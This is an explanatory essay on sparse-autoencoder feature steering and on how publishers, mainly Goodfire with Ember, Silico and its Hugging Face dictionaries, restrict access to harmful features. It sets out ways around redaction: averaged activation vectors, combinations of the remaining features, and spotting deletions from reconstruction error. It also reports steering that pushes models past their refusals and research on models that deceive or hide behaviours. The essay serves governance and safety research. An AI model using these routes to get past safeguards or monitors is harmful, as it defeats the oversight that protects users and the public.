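# Restricting access to interpretability tools: redacted features, gated steering and remote execution

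## What can be shared, and where access can be restricted

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. For language models, the last few years of research have produced many resources that other people can reuse: catalogues of a model's internal "features", short descriptions of what each feature stands for, websites for browsing them, and services for "steering", where a visitor turns a feature up or down and watches the model's answers change. Some publishers have restricted access to some of these resources. They have deleted features connected with dangerous or explicit material, kept steering on their own servers, vetted applicants, or run outsiders' experiments themselves and sent back only the results. How much any of these measures can do depends on what a feature is mathematically.

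### Activations, features and labels

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has a vector of numbers, called its activations, which later layers use in their computations. In a large model, this vector has several thousand entries, and a single entry rarely means anything by itself. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe the usual working assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. On this view, a model can represent more concepts than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. They find the theory useful but acknowledge that it has not been tested much.

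A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector x, turns it into a much longer vector h, and rebuilds x from h:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned numbers, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a simple function that, in the plainest version, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes down the squared distance between x and x̂, together with a penalty on the size of the entries of h. Because of the penalty nearly all of those entries end up at zero, and the SAE has to account for each activation with the few that remain. Each entry h_i measures how active one feature is. Column i of W_dec, written v_i from here on, is that feature's vector, so the second equation is a weighted sum:

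x̂ = b_dec + h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + …

The full set of these vectors is the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

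Training does not give features names, so labels have to be added separately. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in September 2024 by Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, describes a typical way of doing this. Goodfire collected passages that activated each feature, weakly or strongly, asked Claude what they had in common, and used the answer as the label. To test a label, the company gave it to a language model with four passages, only one of which activated the feature, and counted how often the model picked the right one. The method worked poorly for some of the most influential features, which tend to activate on punctuation or special tokens. Claude would describe the token but miss the information about the context that Llama had stored there.

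Poor labels can make steering less effective even when the vectors are good. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that grades steered text on fluency, following the instruction and including the target concept, SAEs scored below simple baselines. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the same public collection of dictionaries but relabelled the features by matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. Their steering performed almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, so the new labels may not explain all of the improvement.

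### Steering adds a vector

The reconstruction is never exact. Write ε for whatever it misses, so that x = x̂ + ε. To steer with feature i, Templeton and colleagues leave ε alone, replace h_i with a chosen value z, and decode again. All the other terms in the sum stay as they were, so the new activation is

x̃ = x̂ − h_i v_i + z v_i + ε = x + (z − h_i) v_i

and the model runs its remaining layers on x̃ in place of x. The encoder's only contribution is the current value h_i. Where the feature is inactive, h_i is zero, and steering consists of adding z times v_i. A negative z subtracts a multiple of the vector.

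In a toy example, activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features, with vectors v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (0, 1) and v_3 = (0.6, 0.8). The rows of W_enc are the same three vectors, b_enc = (−1, −1, −1.6) and b_dec is zero. For x = (3, 1), the encoder computes 3 − 1 = 2 for feature 1, 1 − 1 = 0 for feature 2 and 2.6 − 1.6 = 1 for feature 3. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), so ε = (3, 1) − (2.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.2).

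Suppose feature 3 stands for scam emails and someone sets it to 6. Decoding (2, 0, 6) gives (5.6, 4.8), and adding ε gives (6, 5). The formula gives the same result in one step: (3, 1) + (6 − 1) × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 5).

If feature 3 is deleted from the dictionary, a user who holds the model can still average the activations over a set of scam emails and over a set of ordinary ones, which doesn't require the dictionary. If the averages are (2.5, 3.1) and (1, 1.1), their difference is (1.5, 2), which points exactly along v_3. Adding twice that difference to x gives (6, 5) again.

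In practice, a vector averaged from examples does not always steer as well as a feature. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked and built an alternative vector for each from only one or two example texts. The alternative steered about as well in two cases and gave nothing useful in five, including one where the feature was for making methamphetamine. They expected that with more examples such methods might match or outperform features. Both kinds of vector can be used in the same way. Neuronpedia, a public feature explorer, steers by default by adding a vector multiplied by a strength, and users can upload their own vector and steer with it as they would with a dictionary feature, according to its documentation page *Steering*.

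So the direction is part of the model, and a dictionary is one incomplete list of such directions. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when Templeton and colleagues asked, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. Dictionaries also divide concepts differently. The smallest of their three dictionaries had a single San Francisco feature, which became eleven narrower ones in the largest, so anyone who wants to delete a concept has to find all of its features.

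Training a feature dictionary twice on the same data produces two lists of features that only partly overlap. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting point of a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared across the different runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 features on GPT-2, a much smaller model, and a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. The gap between the two results is hard to interpret because the models and the dictionary sizes both differ.

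In the GPT-2 study, the features that reappeared across runs accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting the next token, and they more often represented phrases and broader groups of meaning. The features that failed to reappear mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments or capital letters, and even they fell within a region of activation space that every run recovered. If this carries over to larger models, a second dictionary would probably contain many of the concepts that a publisher had removed from the first, though perhaps divided among features differently.

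### What a user needs in order to steer

Picking an idea by name and turning it up takes the model's weights, the dictionary, the labels and computing power. The weights produce the activations and finish the computation after someone has changed those activations. The dictionary supplies v_i, and the labels show which of perhaps several million features to pick.

Goodfire published a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, as a single 4.3 GB file in *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*. It covers only layer 50. The model takes up about 140 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter, far more than an ordinary graphics card holds. Many people could therefore download the dictionary but lack the hardware to run the model.

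Labels, dictionaries and weights also differ in how easily a user can replace them. Labels are the easiest to do without. Templeton and colleagues mostly found features by giving the model a sentence on the topic and looking at which features activated most strongly. Replacing a dictionary takes more work, because the user needs either a new training run or a set of example texts for each concept. Nothing can substitute for missing weights, because v_i is a direction in one particular model's activations.

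### Where each restriction acts

The case for keeping software on a server and letting people use it remotely goes back to Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*. Shevlane distinguished use controls, which govern who may do what with an AI system, from modification and reproduction controls, which prevent users from making a version without the use controls. A publisher who hands over a file gives up most of both, since recipients can alter it or pass it on and the publisher cannot take it back. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what outside researchers would need under this arrangement. Interpretability was among the most demanding fields, because it involves reading activations and often, as in steering, changing them. None of the 25 interpretability papers they surveyed relied only on a programming interface (API)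 to someone else's model. They proposed research APIs that would give trusted researchers the minimum access their work requires.

The restrictions on interpretability tools act at different points:

| Restriction | What it acts on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Entries in the dictionary, labels or example texts | The weights, and any direction a user finds another way |
| Hosted-only steering | The dictionary and the computing power, both of which stay with the publisher | Independent work by anyone who has the weights and hardware |
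| Vetting of applicants | The choice of who receives a component | Copying, if the component is a file |
| Remote execution | The weights, which never leave the host's machines | Whatever experiments the host permits |
| Licence terms | The user's promise about how to use a file | Every technical possibility |

Redacting a feature can mean hiding its example texts, removing its label or deleting its vector. Hiding the example texts leaves the label and the vector in place. If the label is removed too, a user who has the model can work out a new one from the vector. Only deleting the vector removes an input that the steering formula needs. Shevlane's chapter contains an early warning about such partial measures. Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This blocked all output, inoffensive as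 well as offensive, but users who found replacement code online could restore all of it.

A hosted service can combine several controls. Goodfire's first hosted service filtered features, example texts, user inputs and model outputs, and safety researchers could request the removed features. Steering ran on Goodfire's own system, so the company controlled every request. Remote execution gives outsiders more freedom. In the version Shevlane sketched, a researcher uploads an analysis tool, the developer runs it on the private model, and only the results come back. The National Deep Inference Fabric now runs a broadly similar service for research.

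### Two kinds of harm

Publishers who restrict features usually have one of two harms in mind, and often both. One is exposure, where people come across offensive text while browsing. A feature's page normally shows the passages that activate it most strongly, and for a feature that responds to racial slurs, those will be among the worst passages in the sample. For this reason, Templeton and colleagues kept the examples for their hate and bias features out of the main text and listed such features in an appendix with a warning.

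Misuse here means getting a model to behave in ways its training normally prevents. Claude 3 Sonnet refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but with the scam-email feature set to ten times its highest observed value, it wrote one asking for $1,000,000. With a feature for hatred and slurs set to twenty times its maximum, it produced racist abuse interrupted by passages condemning itself. Goodfire also expected that steering could elicit jailbreaks, outputs that get past a model's safeguards.

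A measure that reduces one harm may not reduce the other. Blanking out the example texts addresses exposure but leaves the vector just as usable. Deleting the vector makes misuse somewhat harder, but offensive passages can still appear under neighbouring features that nobody thought to remove.

Deletion can also remove useful features, because a feature that activates on harmful material does not necessarily push the model towards harm. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to synthesise methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal was a general one, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. A filter that removes features by topic would very likely remove that feature, which a researcher studying how the model refuses would need.

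## Goodfire's hosted service: removing harmful features before users see them

Goodfire used this kind of topic filter on a public service. In September 2024 it opened a preview where visitors could steer a small Llama model, and in December it launched a commercial service called Ember. Both left out features that the company considered harmful. Goodfire deprecated the interface and the API in February 2026, which also shows the risk of relying on someone else's server for research.

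### The preview and Ember

The preview was a chat window in which Goodfire ran Llama 3 8B Instruct with a feature dictionary attached at layer 19. Visitors could see which features had contributed most to a reply and turn them up or down. To find the features behind a token, Goodfire subtracted the average score of all possible tokens from the model's score for that token, then used gradients to estimate each feature's contribution to the difference. It summed the estimates over every position in the text and displayed the features with the highest totals. Visitors could set a feature to any value from −h_max to h_max, the highest value Goodfire had seen in its labelling data, and negative values blocked the feature.

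Ember launched on 23 December 2024 and let developers call a similar system from their own code. Goodfire described it as the first hosted API for this sort of interpretability. It offered Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Its early users included the retailer Rakuten and two organisations that test AI systems for safety, Apollo Research and Haize Labs.

According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a developer with an API key could search for features by meaning, or supply two sets of conversations and get the features that distinguished them. A third tool, Auto Steer, chose features and their strengths based on a description of the desired behaviour. Developers could also see which features were active in a conversation, export their activations to train a classifier, and attach conditions to a model, such as one that stopped it writing if its pirate features rose above 0.75.

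### What Goodfire filtered

Goodfire removed three categories of features before releasing Ember: harmful or dangerous content, explicit material, and malicious behaviours. As in the preview, it also screened inputs and outputs, and safety researchers could ask for the removed features by email. Goodfire promised to evaluate these requests carefully but did not publish any criteria.

Each filter can catch some of what the others miss. The input filter blocks direct requests for forbidden content. The output filter is the only one that checks what the model wrote, and it works the same way whether the user elicited the text with an ordinary jailbreak prompt or with a harmful feature that Goodfire missed.

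A text filter was little help, however, when a developer exported feature values for a thousand conversations, because the result was a table of numerical activations with no text to screen. For that use, Goodfire had to rely on removing features and checking the conversations the developer sent in.

### Counting the removed features

*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, which Goodfire published on the same day as Ember, reports that the company filtered out about 30% of the features in its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary and about 3.5% of those in its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. Both figures include dead features, which never or almost never activate. Training often leaves some of these in a dictionary, and users lose very little when they are removed.

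Goodfire did not say how many of the removed features were dead rather than harmful, so the published figures don't show which model's dictionary lost the larger share of harmful features. Out of every 1,000 features, Goodfire removed about 300 from the smaller model's dictionary and 35 from the larger one's. These figures are only upper limits on how many harmful features it removed. If 290 of the 300 and 5 of the 35 were dead, the smaller model's dictionary would have lost 10 harmful features per 1,000 and the larger one's 30. Other splits give the opposite result.

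The number of dead features also depends on how the dictionary is trained. For the earlier Llama 3 8B preview, Goodfire tried a mixture of web text and several kinds of chat data, which produced dictionaries with far more dead and rarely active features than one trained on a single chat dataset. A difference in training could therefore account for much of the gap between 30% and 3.5%, even if the two models had learned similar amounts of harmful material.

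An exact count of harmful features would still be a poor measure of harm, because it would partly depend on the texts used to train the dictionary. Goodfire used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, which Goodfire traced to parts of that collection. A dictionary can only learn features for things that come up in its training data. With tamer conversations, Goodfire would probably have found fewer such features in the same Llama model, even though the model would have been just as capable of writing the same material.

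Counting also gives every feature the same weight. A feature that responds to a crime scene in a novel counts as much as one that can make the model write threats, and two nearly identical features count separately.

Goodfire argued that publishing dictionaries for the leading open models of the time would not meaningfully affect the most serious risks, such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. It planned to develop safety evaluations as it moved to stronger models, and to base a Responsible Scaling Plan on those evaluations. Goodfire's argument and the remark about graphic crime suggest that the filter mainly protected users from unpleasant text, although Goodfire also named misuse as a concern.

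Strong steering can also make answers less accurate. Goodfire asked the 70B model about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a feature for pirate speech. At a strength of 0.4, a little pirate speech appeared, and at around 0.5 the whole style changed. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1 many were wrong, and some of the quantities had turned into nautical units. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong, yet Claude still gave the answer a high score, because it was grading for coherence and pirate style. Someone who steers a model into giving forbidden instructions might get inaccurate ones too. That's only a guess based on one astronomy question, and a user could avoid the problem by steering less strongly.

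### Why labels are a poor basis for filtering

Goodfire did not explain how it decided which features belonged to its three categories. The obvious evidence to use was each feature's label and example texts, which only describe when the feature activates.

Goodfire's tests of its labels also checked only what a feature responds to, not the effect of steering it. This was true even of the stricter version, which took its incorrect passages from features with very similar labels.

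In the preview, Goodfire found that some features steered the model easily, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It suspected that the model spreads some concepts over several layers. A dictionary at layer 19 would then capture only part of such a concept, and later layers would add the rest regardless of what the user had changed. For the 70B model, Goodfire found features for fine distinctions between types of behaviour, but it had not yet checked whether these features had different effects.

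A filter that relies on labels can therefore delete a feature that has an alarming label but does nothing when steered, or one that the model uses to refuse. It can also keep a feature with a dull label and a strong effect. This seems especially likely for features that activate on punctuation and special tokens, which Goodfire's method labelled poorly. If such a feature helps set the tone of a violent reply, a search for violent labels won't find it. Goodfire suggested that future labelling should take into account the effects of suppressing or strengthening a feature. Such labels would suit a safety filter much better.

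Duplicates cause another problem. Goodfire often found what it called "echo" features, which seemed to activate on similar inputs. The penalty used in training helps to explain them. It adds up the sizes of all the active entries, so one feature with vector v and activation 1 costs 1. Two features that share the vector v and have activations of ½ cost

½ + ½ = 1

and contribute the same amount to the reconstruction:

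½ v + ½ v = v

The penalty gives training no reason to merge the two.

Goodfire could usually increase a behaviour by turning up one echo, but to prevent a behaviour it often had to set several echoes to negative values. The company thought that later layers might amplify a strengthened feature and restore a removed one.

Deleting features to make a service safer can hinder defensive use more than harmful use if the filter misses some of them. A user who wants the harmful behaviour may need only one related feature that the filter missed, while a researcher who wants to suppress that behaviour may need all of them, including those the filter removed.

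The same goes for concepts that a dictionary divides into narrower features, as Anthropic's largest dictionary did with San Francisco. Suppose a harmful concept has eleven features and a filter recognises each of them 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of removing all eleven is

0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

so in more than two cases out of five at least one survives. Real mistakes are probably correlated, because similar features get similar labels, and this would make complete removal more likely. A surviving feature might also carry only a small part of the concept. Even so, a filter can be very accurate for individual features and still fail to remove the idea. Goodfire's preference for dictionaries with fewer features, which it found better for steering, may have helped a little, since smaller dictionaries tend to divide concepts less finely.

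### Combining the features that remain

Ember also let users change several features at once, and this creates another way around a deletion. In the earlier toy example, turning up the scam-email feature moved the activation from (3, 1) to (6, 5). With that feature deleted, the two left in the dictionary have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A user could raise the first by 3 and the second by 4:

(3, 1) + 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (6, 5)

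The result is the same, and the user never touches the deleted feature.

Real dictionaries usually contain many more vectors than an activation has entries, so even after a filter removes some, combinations of the rest can almost certainly produce any direction in the space. But finding the right combination is much harder than in the example. Ember's documented functions let a user work with feature names and activation values, but not the vectors themselves, and the user might have needed to adjust many features together. Limits on how far each feature could move would have made this even harder.

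On the other hand, Ember did some of the searching for its users. Auto Steer picked features and strengths from a description, and another search picked features by comparing two sets of conversations. Both could only choose from the features Goodfire had left in the dictionary, but a user might still have reached a removed concept through them without ever seeing its label. Testing how close they could get would have been worthwhile, but Goodfire did not report such a test when it launched the service.

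### What a host can do

Someone who found such a combination on Ember would still have had to get the resulting text past the output filter. The main advantage of a hosted service over a published file is that the publisher can check the output and block it if it is harmful, without having to predict which features will turn out to be dangerous. Goodfire gave no error rates for its filters in its launch posts, so it's hard to tell how often they worked.

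A host can also keep records. In the code Goodfire gave developers, each request included the conversation and the feature changes, and the developer's key identified the account. Goodfire could therefore see who had turned up which feature, by how much and for what prompt. It could also connect a series of harmless-looking requests from one account and withdraw the key. A company that has published a file has no comparable way to learn what people do with it.

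The host can still use the features it hides. Users could tell Ember to stop a reply when a chosen feature became too active. Goodfire could have run the same check itself on the features it had hidden from users, so that a feature for planning violence triggered an alert but nobody outside the company could steer with it. Goodfire did not describe doing this on Ember.

Goodfire's own jailbreak experiment worked in a similar way. Goodfire set the model to turn up its refusal feature whenever a pattern typical of jailbreaks appeared, and tested it on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak tests. It reported a drastic improvement in resistance without any loss of performance or speed. Goodfire shared the notebook with Ember's users, so the features the notebook needed were presumably still available to them. A stricter topic filter could have removed the jailbreak features, and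 users could not then have built this defence.

### What the filter cost researchers

The lack of a feature for graphic crime mattered little to most customers, but it could be exactly the feature an auditor needed. Testing whether Llama distinguishes a murder in a crime novel from a request for help with a murder requires features for violence, and building a classifier for abusive messages requires features that respond to abuse. Goodfire promoted auditing and red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as among the most promising uses of its technology, but its public service left out some of the features that such testers would look for first.

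The gaps also made negative results harder to interpret. If a search on Ember found no feature for a kind of threat, there were at least three possible reasons: the model did not represent it as a single direction, the dictionary had failed to learn it, or Goodfire had deleted it. Users of the public service could not easily tell which reason applied. A deleted feature could also have been the main cause of a reply without appearing in the list of most influential features.

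Offering access on request by email was a reasonable answer to this, and Goodfire acknowledged that the unmoderated dictionaries had legitimate research uses. The arrangement resembled the research access Bucknall and Trager had proposed. But without published criteria, a student or independent researcher could not know in advance whether Goodfire would agree. Anyone checking the resulting study would also have needed Goodfire's permission.

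### After the service closed

In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its older research posts saying that it had deprecated the demo interface and the API, but the notice didn't include a reason. That month it also presented a new platform, which it called a "model design environment".

The company's view of steering had also changed. Many Ember users had found that too little steering did nothing and too much produced gibberish. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, chief technology officer Dan Balsam now attributed this to the shape of the model's concepts. Llama-like models may arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, so a straight push from Monday to Friday goes through the middle, which doesn't correspond to any day. Balsam also called steering "cheating" as a solution, since it can show that a mechanism matters without fixing the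 training that produced it. These views would give Goodfire less reason to maintain a service built around straight-line steering, though this is only one possible explanation for the closure.

Some published work depended directly on the service. Besides the jailbreak experiment, Goodfire had used Ember to build a classifier for the sentiment of financial texts. The classifier was a small decision tree that used only three features of Llama 3.1 8B, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and it reached 75% accuracy. Goodfire provided notebooks so that others could follow both experiments, but they relied on an API that the company no longer supports.

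Public demonstrations have the same problem. At a 2025 conference, Goodfire's Mark Bissell gave a Llama model an email address and told it never to reveal the address. According to AI Engineer, the organiser, the model agreed, then supplied the address as soon as Bissell asked for it. Ember let Bissell select a token from the reply and inspect the features behind it. Anyone investigating that failure now needs other tools.

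Someone with enough time could rebuild much of this work. The dictionaries behind Ember have been available to download since January 2025, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The sentiment classifier should be the easiest to rebuild, because it needs only the smaller model, three features and a set of labelled texts. The jailbreak defence would need new code to detect the pattern and change the activations. A customised model saved on Ember is less useful, because the saved file contains instructions for Goodfire's system but not the model or the feature vectors.

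Outsiders probably can't recover other parts. They can't measure what the input and output filters would have blocked, or repeat an Auto Steer result exactly without Goodfire's method for selecting features. Claude produced some of the steering scores, so even a perfect copy of Ember would depend on another company's model for grading.

### Silico and its terms

The new platform became Silico. Ember let people adjust the features of two Llama models, whereas Silico provides AI agents that plan and run experiments on models, including customers' own. The show notes for an episode of The Cognitive Revolution list an individual subscription at $1,000 a month, which at launch paid for about five to ten autonomous experiments a week. In the episode's introduction, the host describes the same sum as the price of one seat for enterprise customers. Goodfire planned special pricing and grants for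 safety researchers. Visitors to Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, had to request access.

The restrictions on Silico depend more on the experiment and the model than on a feature's topic. Balsam saw no harm in letting a user remove the refusal direction from a small open-weight model. Doing the same to a highly capable agent with trillions of parameters could cause real damage, and Goodfire would not want to allow it. The company also restricts cybersecurity work unless the customer talks to it first. Its guardrails include language models that review what users do and monitors that read activations, but Balsam would not describe them in detail because doing so would make them easier to get around. Balsam thinks reasonable guardrails are fairly easy to build, but that it is difficult to decide when to apply them without blocking legitimate research.

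This approach avoids some of the problems with labels. Goodfire can let a safety researcher study a violent feature in a small model while stopping someone else from disabling a large model's safeguards, even if both experiments use the same technique. The approach also relies more on the company's judgement, and outsiders, who haven't seen the rules, can't easily check its decisions.

Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* show how much control a host can keep through a contract. Customers may use the platform only for their internal business purposes. Goodfire collects usage logs, and the terms also cover data such as prompts, tool calls and outputs. It can suspend a customer's account if it reasonably decides that their use creates a security, legal or operational risk. For customers with an ordinary contract, Goodfire promises not to materially reduce the core functions during their paid term.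 But it can end pilot access at any time unless the order form provides otherwise, which would leave a researcher on a trial account as exposed as Ember's users were.

Silico's future is unclear. In September 2026 the menu on the web page for Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) still listed the product, with pages for pricing and access. By November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire had dropped the name from the menu and was inviting visitors to talk to the team. Goodfire may have withdrawn Silico, renamed it or only redesigned the site.

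The analyst firm Verdantix lists Silico as a macOS download for individual researchers, with an enterprise version that teams can install on their own infrastructure. If the agents and models run on a customer's machines, Goodfire would have fewer chances to monitor or stop an experiment than it had on Ember, unless the software sends data back to the company.

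## Goodfire's downloadable dictionaries: redaction inside a published file

Goodfire had already given up much of this control on 10 January 2025, less than three weeks after launching Ember. It published the service's dictionaries on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where anyone could download them. In the announcement, Goodfire described them as a way to speed up interpretability research and did not mention any removals. But on the model cards, the documentation pages that accompany the files, Goodfire says that it removed "toxic features" from the Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries before release, and invites safety researchers who want them to send an email. Neither card defines "toxic", so the removed entries may not match the three categories that Goodfire filtered on Ember.

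### Control after the download

Removing features is the only control Goodfire had on Ember that it can also apply to a downloadable file. Once someone has downloaded the dictionary, Goodfire can't see their prompts, block a reply or withdraw a key.

Goodfire also cannot correct a mistake in copies that people already have. It could still replace the file on Hugging Face, but in September 2026 its page there still listed both dictionaries as last updated on 11 January 2025. So the choice of what to remove was made when Goodfire knew least about what its features did.

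People who have the file can also use it in ways the host never offered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) took vectors that Goodfire had trained for layer 50 of the 70B model and added them at layer 33, because the results were better there. Ember's users could hardly have tried this, since they never saw the vectors. The experiment tested whether a model corrects itself when steering pushes it off topic, for example towards cooking terms while it is explaining how to organise a closet. In 3.8% of nearly 4,900 answers, Llama 3.3 70B broke off, started again and did better. Such recoveries are far too rare to replace a host's safeguards, and McKenzie and colleagues left steering towards harmful content for future work.

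Hardware is less of an obstacle than the model's size suggests. For *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), four independent researchers ran a version of the 70B model compressed to four bits per parameter, which reduces the weights from 140 GB to about 35 GB.

### What deleting an entry changes

Deleting a feature from a dictionary has no effect on the model. Take an activation x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction and ε is the error, and suppose the publisher deletes feature j. The new reconstruction lacks that feature's contribution:

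x̂′ = x̂ − h_j v_j

The error is whatever the reconstruction misses, so it grows by the same amount:

ε′ = x − x̂′ = ε + h_j v_j

Adding the two gives x again. If the user keeps the error term, as Templeton and colleagues did when they steered Claude, the later layers receive exactly the same input as they would with the full dictionary.

In the earlier toy example, x was (3, 1). Feature 1 was active at 2 and the scam-email feature, with vector (0.6, 0.8), at 1. The reconstruction was (2.6, 0.8) and the error (0.4, 0.2). Without the scam-email feature, the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0) and the error is (1, 1), which still add up to (3, 1). If a user now raises feature 1 from 2 to 4, the result is

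(4, 0) + (1, 1) = (5, 1)

The full dictionary also gives (3, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 1). In both cases the scam-email component passes to the next layer, and redaction changes only the user's view of it.

The component would disappear if someone ran the model on the reconstruction alone, since the next layer would receive (2, 0). But this would also throw away everything else the dictionary fails to capture, and someone who wanted to generate scam emails would have no reason to do this.

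A deletion may also be detectable from the dictionary's errors. In the example, the squared length of the error rises from 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2 to 1² + 1² = 2. Someone with the file and the model could compare errors across topics. Unusually large errors on texts about violent crime, mostly pointing the same way, would suggest a missing feature and give its approximate direction. They would not prove that Goodfire had deleted anything, because a dictionary also does badly on topics that were rare in its training data.

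Auditors who work from the file face the same gaps as those who used Ember. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of finding hidden behaviours, used the 70B dictionary. An AI agent investigated versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have a concealed quirk. One of its tools took the 50 most active features at each token over 50 prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discarded features that concerned only syntax, along with positions where the remaining features didn't fit together. If Goodfire had deleted a feature that belonged in the top 50, the 51st would take its place without any sign of a gap. This probably mattered little for quirks like excessive pep or self-promotion, since a toxicity filter would remove few features related to them, but it would matter more in an audit for hidden abusive behaviour.

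### Blanked or cut out?

Goodfire could have deleted a feature by cutting it out of the file, which would make the file smaller, or by overwriting its numbers, which would leave the file's size unchanged. The file's size suggests that Goodfire overwrote the numbers.

For each feature, the file holds one row of the encoder matrix and one column of the decoder matrix. In the 70B model each has 8,192 numbers. The Goodfire listing on Hugging Face shows that the file stores ordinary 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, so one feature needs

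2 × 8,192 × 4 = 65,536 bytes

A dictionary with 65,536 features, at 65,536 bytes per feature, would need about 4.29 GB, plus 0.3 MB for the offsets. The listed size is 4.3 GB. Goodfire reported removing 3.5% of this dictionary's features for Ember. If it had cut the same share from the downloadable file, about 63,240 features would remain and the file would be about 4.14 GB.

This argument depends on the dictionary having originally had 65,536 features. DeLeeuw and colleagues downloaded the 70B file and give its width as 65K. Neuronpedia has a page for feature 65,512 of the same dictionary, and if numbering starts at zero, the last of 65,536 features would be 65,535. The total of 65,536 is also exactly eight times 8,192, and developers usually choose a round multiple for a dictionary's width. Removing an arbitrary number of entries would be unlikely to leave such a multiple.

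The 8B dictionary provides a stronger test, because Goodfire removed about 30% of its features for Ember. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) gives the width of the published version as 65,536. If Goodfire had renumbered the remaining features, the highest number would be about 45,875. But DeLeeuw and colleagues, who got their 8B features through Goodfire's API, list feature 48,374, "Quantity fields in structured data". So Goodfire apparently kept the original numbering on the service too.

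McKenzie and colleagues used Ember's comparison search to find 26 features that distinguished on-topic from off-topic answers, then set those features to zero in their own experiments. This kind of work is simplest if a feature's number on Ember refers to the same vector in the downloadable file.

A reader can't tell from the file's size whether Goodfire blanked any entries, or how thoroughly, because an untouched file would be just as large. Thoroughness matters because each feature has two sets of numbers, an encoder row and a decoder column. If a publisher erases only the encoder row, the feature never activates, but a user can still steer with the decoder column, v_j. If the publisher erases only the decoder column, the encoder row remains, and it often points in a similar direction. In the toy example the two are identical, so erasing only one would hide nothing from a user who knew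 to check the other.

A few lines of code would settle this by counting the rows and columns that contain only zeros. If the published files used the same removal lists as Ember, the 70B dictionary should have roughly 2,300 blank entries and the 8B one roughly 19,700. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

### Working without Goodfire's labels

The files came without labels. Both cards directed readers to Ember's software kit for the labels and gave no safety reason for keeping them there. Ember was a commercial product, so Goodfire may have kept the labels there to attract users. In August 2026, six months after the company deprecated the API, the card for the Goodfire 8B dictionary still directed readers to the kit.

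Until then, a study could easily end up relying on both the file and the service. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions hidden in Base64, a way of encoding text, without revealing them. A smaller model had to guess each instruction from the features active on the encoded text. The vectors came from Goodfire's file and the descriptions from its API, but the researchers had to measure for themselves how often each feature activated, using two million tokens of web text.

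They also tried replacing each feature's description with a list of the tokens whose vectors were most similar to the feature's vector. Making this list requires only the file and the model. Across the whole study, token lists from this and other methods helped the guessing model more than written descriptions did. However, the secrets were short and specific, which suits a list of words.

Other researchers chose features by their activations. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave the 70B model 149 prompts that offered a chance of insider trading. They averaged each unlabelled feature's activation over the replies where the model traded and over those where it refused, then ranked the features by the difference. Plots of the activations showed the two kinds of reply in separate clusters, though some of that separation may reflect differences in how the prompts were worded. *Detecting and Controlling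 Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* used a stricter test on the 8B dictionary, keeping only features whose activation rose steadily across seven levels of increasingly sycophantic text.

Having the labels didn't guarantee that steering would work. DeLeeuw and colleagues also played a game with the hosted 70B model in which lying helped it to win, and they searched Goodfire's labels for deception. They found more than 100 related features, including one for "tactical deception and misdirection methods", so Goodfire's filter for malicious behaviours had evidently left many in place. Turning these features down as far as possible did not stop the model lying about its role, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it mentioning bananas.

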